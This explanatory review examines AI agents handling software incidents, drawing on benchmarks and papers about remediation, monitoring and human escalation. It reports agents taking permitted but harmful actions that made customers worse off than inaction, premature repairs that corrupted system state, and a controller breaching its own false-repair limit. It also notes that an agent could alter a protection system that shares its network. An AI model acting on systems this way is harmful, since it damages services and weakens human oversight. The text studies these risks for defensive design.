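Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, measure harm directly, by comparing an agent's results with those of doing nothing.

They put an agent in charge of a service for about 90 minutes and introduced around 60 faults in the first hour, with about six active at a time. Every two minutes the agent got a chance to act. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it. To measure the effect on customers, Tian and colleagues counted the requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, then divided by the same count from a run with no agent:

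degradation level = degraded requests with the agent / degraded requests with no action

A level of 100% means the agent made no difference, and anything higher means customers would have been better off without it. Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model exceeded 100%. The table shows six of the ten methods, each averaged over three services.

| Method | With Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
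|---|---|---|
| RAG, which makes one plan at each turn | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| ORBIT, which never changed anything | 92.8% | 98.6% |

This is the right measurement, but it is noisy. ORBIT took no action with either model, so both of its figures should be 100%. OpsMem with Kimi made only five changes in three runs, but its level was 124.3%. Either one of those changes did exceptional damage, or chance alone can move the figure by a quarter. RAG's 150.5% is the most likely to reflect real harm. Of its 68 actions, 47% targeted services with no active fault. But another method, Keep-agent, took 69 actions with the same model, aimed almost as many of them at services without a fault, and finished at 92.1%. More runs with no agent would show how much of the spread is due to chance.

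It is much clearer that the agents failed to repair faults. The best method, a fixed table of rules with no language model, fixed only 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Agents often found the right service but applied the wrong remedy. A simple agent called ReAct with Kimi took 46 actions, and 44 of them targeted services with active faults that it never repaired.

Tian and colleagues deliberately made the schedule harsh and chose inexpensive models over the most capable ones. In easier runs with five faults that stayed in place, ReAct repaired half of the faults, though those runs also differed in other ways.

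The test software also blocked certain operations, such as deleting the whole benchmark environment, and no agent attempted them. Any harm to customers therefore came from actions the agents were allowed to take. Limits on permissions make the worst outcomes less likely, but they don't prevent an agent from using a permitted restart when it is the wrong response.

### Making inaction a choice

Every SREGym problem contains a real fault, so leaving the system alone is never the right choice for an agent there. In ordinary operation, most alarms may be false or may clear without intervention, so a detector that looks good in a test full of faults can perform badly.

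*ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors groups of AI agents and sends corrective advice when a task seems to be failing. In one setting, it caught every failing run but also flagged 73% of the healthy ones. Still, 83% of its alarms were correct, because most runs in that test failed. If it flagged the same shares of failing and healthy runs but only one run in 100 failed, about one alarm in 73 would be correct.

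Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, give the controller other options. Besides 12 kinds of repair, it can do nothing, wait for more evidence or call a person. Before any repair, it estimates three risks:

- how far the effects could spread to other services
- how likely it is that an attempt to reverse the repair would fail
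- how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome

If any one of these exceeds its limit, the controller rejects the repair, however promising it looks. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of success, so a single score for success would treat them as equal, but the restart scores 0.25 for reversibility and clearing the cache scores 0.98.

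In a simulated railway-booking service, this controller had a false-repair rate of 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a standard list of responses. The share of incidents resolved rose slightly, from 76.1% to 78.6%. However, the controller called a person in 36.5% of cases, and the 78.6% includes incidents that people resolved.

If the false-repair rate is a share of all decisions, the controller made 11.2 false repairs per 100 decisions out of at most 63.5 repairs, or about 18%. The standard list, which never called anyone, was wrong just as often when it acted. The controller would then have made fewer false repairs mainly by acting less often, which can still be worthwhile if people are available. The rate also combines repairs that merely failed with repairs that made things worse, so it doesn't measure harm alone.

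Dai and colleagues describe the limit on false repairs as a hard requirement, but the controller exceeded it. The false repair rate was 11.2% with a limit of 10%, and 7.8% with a limit of 5%. To test the effect of wrong diagnoses, they replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents, and the rate rose to 15.1%. Real misdiagnoses may be more dangerous than random ones because they usually fit the evidence, which makes the predictors less likely to disagree.

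The controller hands over fewer cases when staff are busy, to avoid overwhelming them. At half the maximum workload it handed over 27.8% of cases, and at 80% only 2.8%. This is sensible when the workload comes from many small, unrelated faults. But a single shared failure, like the network fault at Amazon in 2011, also keeps staff busy. The controller would then act alone just when its local diagnoses were most likely to be wrong.

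### Separating the observer from the executor

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which divides the agent's authority among three components. One plans the investigation but can't run commands. A second can only read from the system. A third can change the system, but only with commands from an approved list, and it can check the system's state once more before it acts. This prevents the agent from accidentally deleting anything while it is still investigating.

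With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, AOI succeeded in 7 of 13 repair tasks and Stratus in 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, succeeded in 10 without this separation. The comparison is small, but it suggests that the separation didn't make up for a weaker model's poorer choice of repairs. Training the planner didn't improve that choice either, because the executor writes the repair commands. Yang and colleagues measured success rather than damage, so their figures don't show how much harm the separation prevented.

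The planner also never reads the original logs. It sees only summaries written by a fourth component, the compressor. This keeps a long investigation manageable, but if the compressor leaves out the decisive line, the planner has no other way to find it. Hitomi's fault detection likewise depended on one processed estimate. The planner also carries forward its own earlier summaries, so a mistaken conclusion can persist.

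### Undoing a repair that made things worse

Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *STRATUS* that the Stratus agent repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. *STRATUS* sets out a rule called Transactional No-Regression, based on the database concept of a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or are all reversed. The agent makes a repair, checks whether the system is worse than before, and if so undoes the repair before trying something else.

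Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's repair rate, the highest on SREGym, to this ability to undo and retry, although several of them also helped build Stratus. Yang and colleagues, who built a competing system, report seeing Stratus attempt repairs too early and corrupt the system's state. Neither group counts how often undoing failed, so both accounts may be true.

The rule can work only if the agent has a reliable measure of "worse". Stratus checks alarms, system health and whether customers' requests succeed. If those checks miss the damage, the agent keeps the bad repair. In Lawrence, the regulators' only reading came from the abandoned main, so a rule based on it would have given no reason to close the valves.

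The agent must also be able to restore the earlier state. Changing a setting back is easy, but recovering a deleted database may be impossible unless someone has kept a copy, and no one can take back an email that a stranger has read. Even a perfect undo doesn't help customers whose requests failed in the meantime. Designers can make the rule cover more actions by delaying irreversible ones, as Railway now does for deletions.

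### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second language model could review the first one's diagnosis before any repair. As with a second sensor, the value of this check depends on how often both models are wrong at the same time.

Clark and colleagues' check of their marking system allows a rough estimate of how often language models make the same errors. A human expert and three models each judged whether the same 100 diagnoses were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the expert on 5, Kimi K2.5 on 12 and GPT-5.4 on 15. If Kimi and GPT-5.4 made errors independently, they would both be wrong on about 2 diagnoses. But they disagreed with each other on only 3, so GPT-5.4 must have shared all 12 of Kimi's errors. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4 also shared four of Sonnet's five.

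Clark and colleagues reasonably infer from the close agreement between models that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist. The agreement also means that a second model with the same checklist adds little protection. The sample is small, and the expert may have been wrong in some cases, but four shared errors out of five is far above the 15% that Hauge and colleagues suggest for industrial sensors.

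Using a different model for the checker may not be enough to make its errors independent of the agent's. Lu and colleagues found that error patterns were more alike when two models ran inside the same agent software than when the software differed. They compared how common each type of error was, not whether the models failed on the same incidents, but the result suggests that a checker should have its own instructions and tools. A program that measures whether customers' requests now succeed is more independent still, because it doesn't rely on the agent's account.

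### Who should respond first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should be first responders because they now write most code, while the work of running it has barely changed. Engineers still take turns being on call, often at night. If an agent has to call a person, Tane wants it to have already collected the evidence. He doubts that most teams will adopt the idea.

His proposal has the advantage of speed, because a person may need a few minutes to wake up and open a laptop before starting a diagnosis. On SREGym, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 submitted a diagnosis in under two minutes on average, and Claude Code took about five.

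Hochstein fears that agents will make a hard fault worse before anyone calls in a person, and he doesn't expect better models to remove the problem. He argues that people can predict how a colleague will behave, but that an agent may become harder to predict as it becomes more capable.

Tane and Hochstein disagree about whether an agent can recognise a fault it doesn't understand. SREGym gives Hochstein some support, because agents faced with a failing disk gave a familiar explanation instead of recognising the limits of their diagnosis. SRE-Marathon is less alarming, because as faults accumulated, most agents wrote many more reports but made few additional changes. However, neither test gave the agent a way to call a person, so neither measured what they disagree about.

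Companies have begun with less risky work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how a colleague reported at 10 p.m. that about 44 software tests weren't running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) that someone had changed that morning. A mistake in this case would mostly waste engineers' time.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight commercial products using their makers' documentation. One of the most autonomous, from Databricks, tries a fix on copied data and applies it to the real system after a user approves. The paper recommends fixed rules for known faults and language models for faults that need more interpretation. SRE-Marathon lends this recommendation some support, since its table of rules came second among the ten methods.

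Requiring approval for everything would give up much of the speed that Tane wants. It would be better to let agents investigate immediately and make small, reversible repairs without approval, up to a set number of attempts. Repairs that are hard to undo or could affect many services would need a person's approval. Agents could still misdiagnose a failure, but people would have less damage to fix when they did.

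### From software to physical plant

The researchers ran all of these tests on software that they could reset, and Dai and colleagues restored a complete copy of the service after every action. None of the tests put an agent in charge of physical equipment, where a reset can't undo damage such as a burst gas main.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that run industrial equipment. The agencies ask operators to keep people overseeing the AI and to build in fail-safe measures, and they advise against relying on language models for safety decisions.

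A separate protection system is the older safeguard that carries over most directly to industrial agents, because it works the same way whether the controller is a spring or a language model. Comparing sensors and limiting the size and number of actions also carry over, if software outside the agent enforces them. Unlike a gas regulator, however, an agent with a command line might change the protection system's settings if the two share a network. The protection system therefore needs to be inaccessible to the agent's tools, and it must not rely on the agent's measurements.
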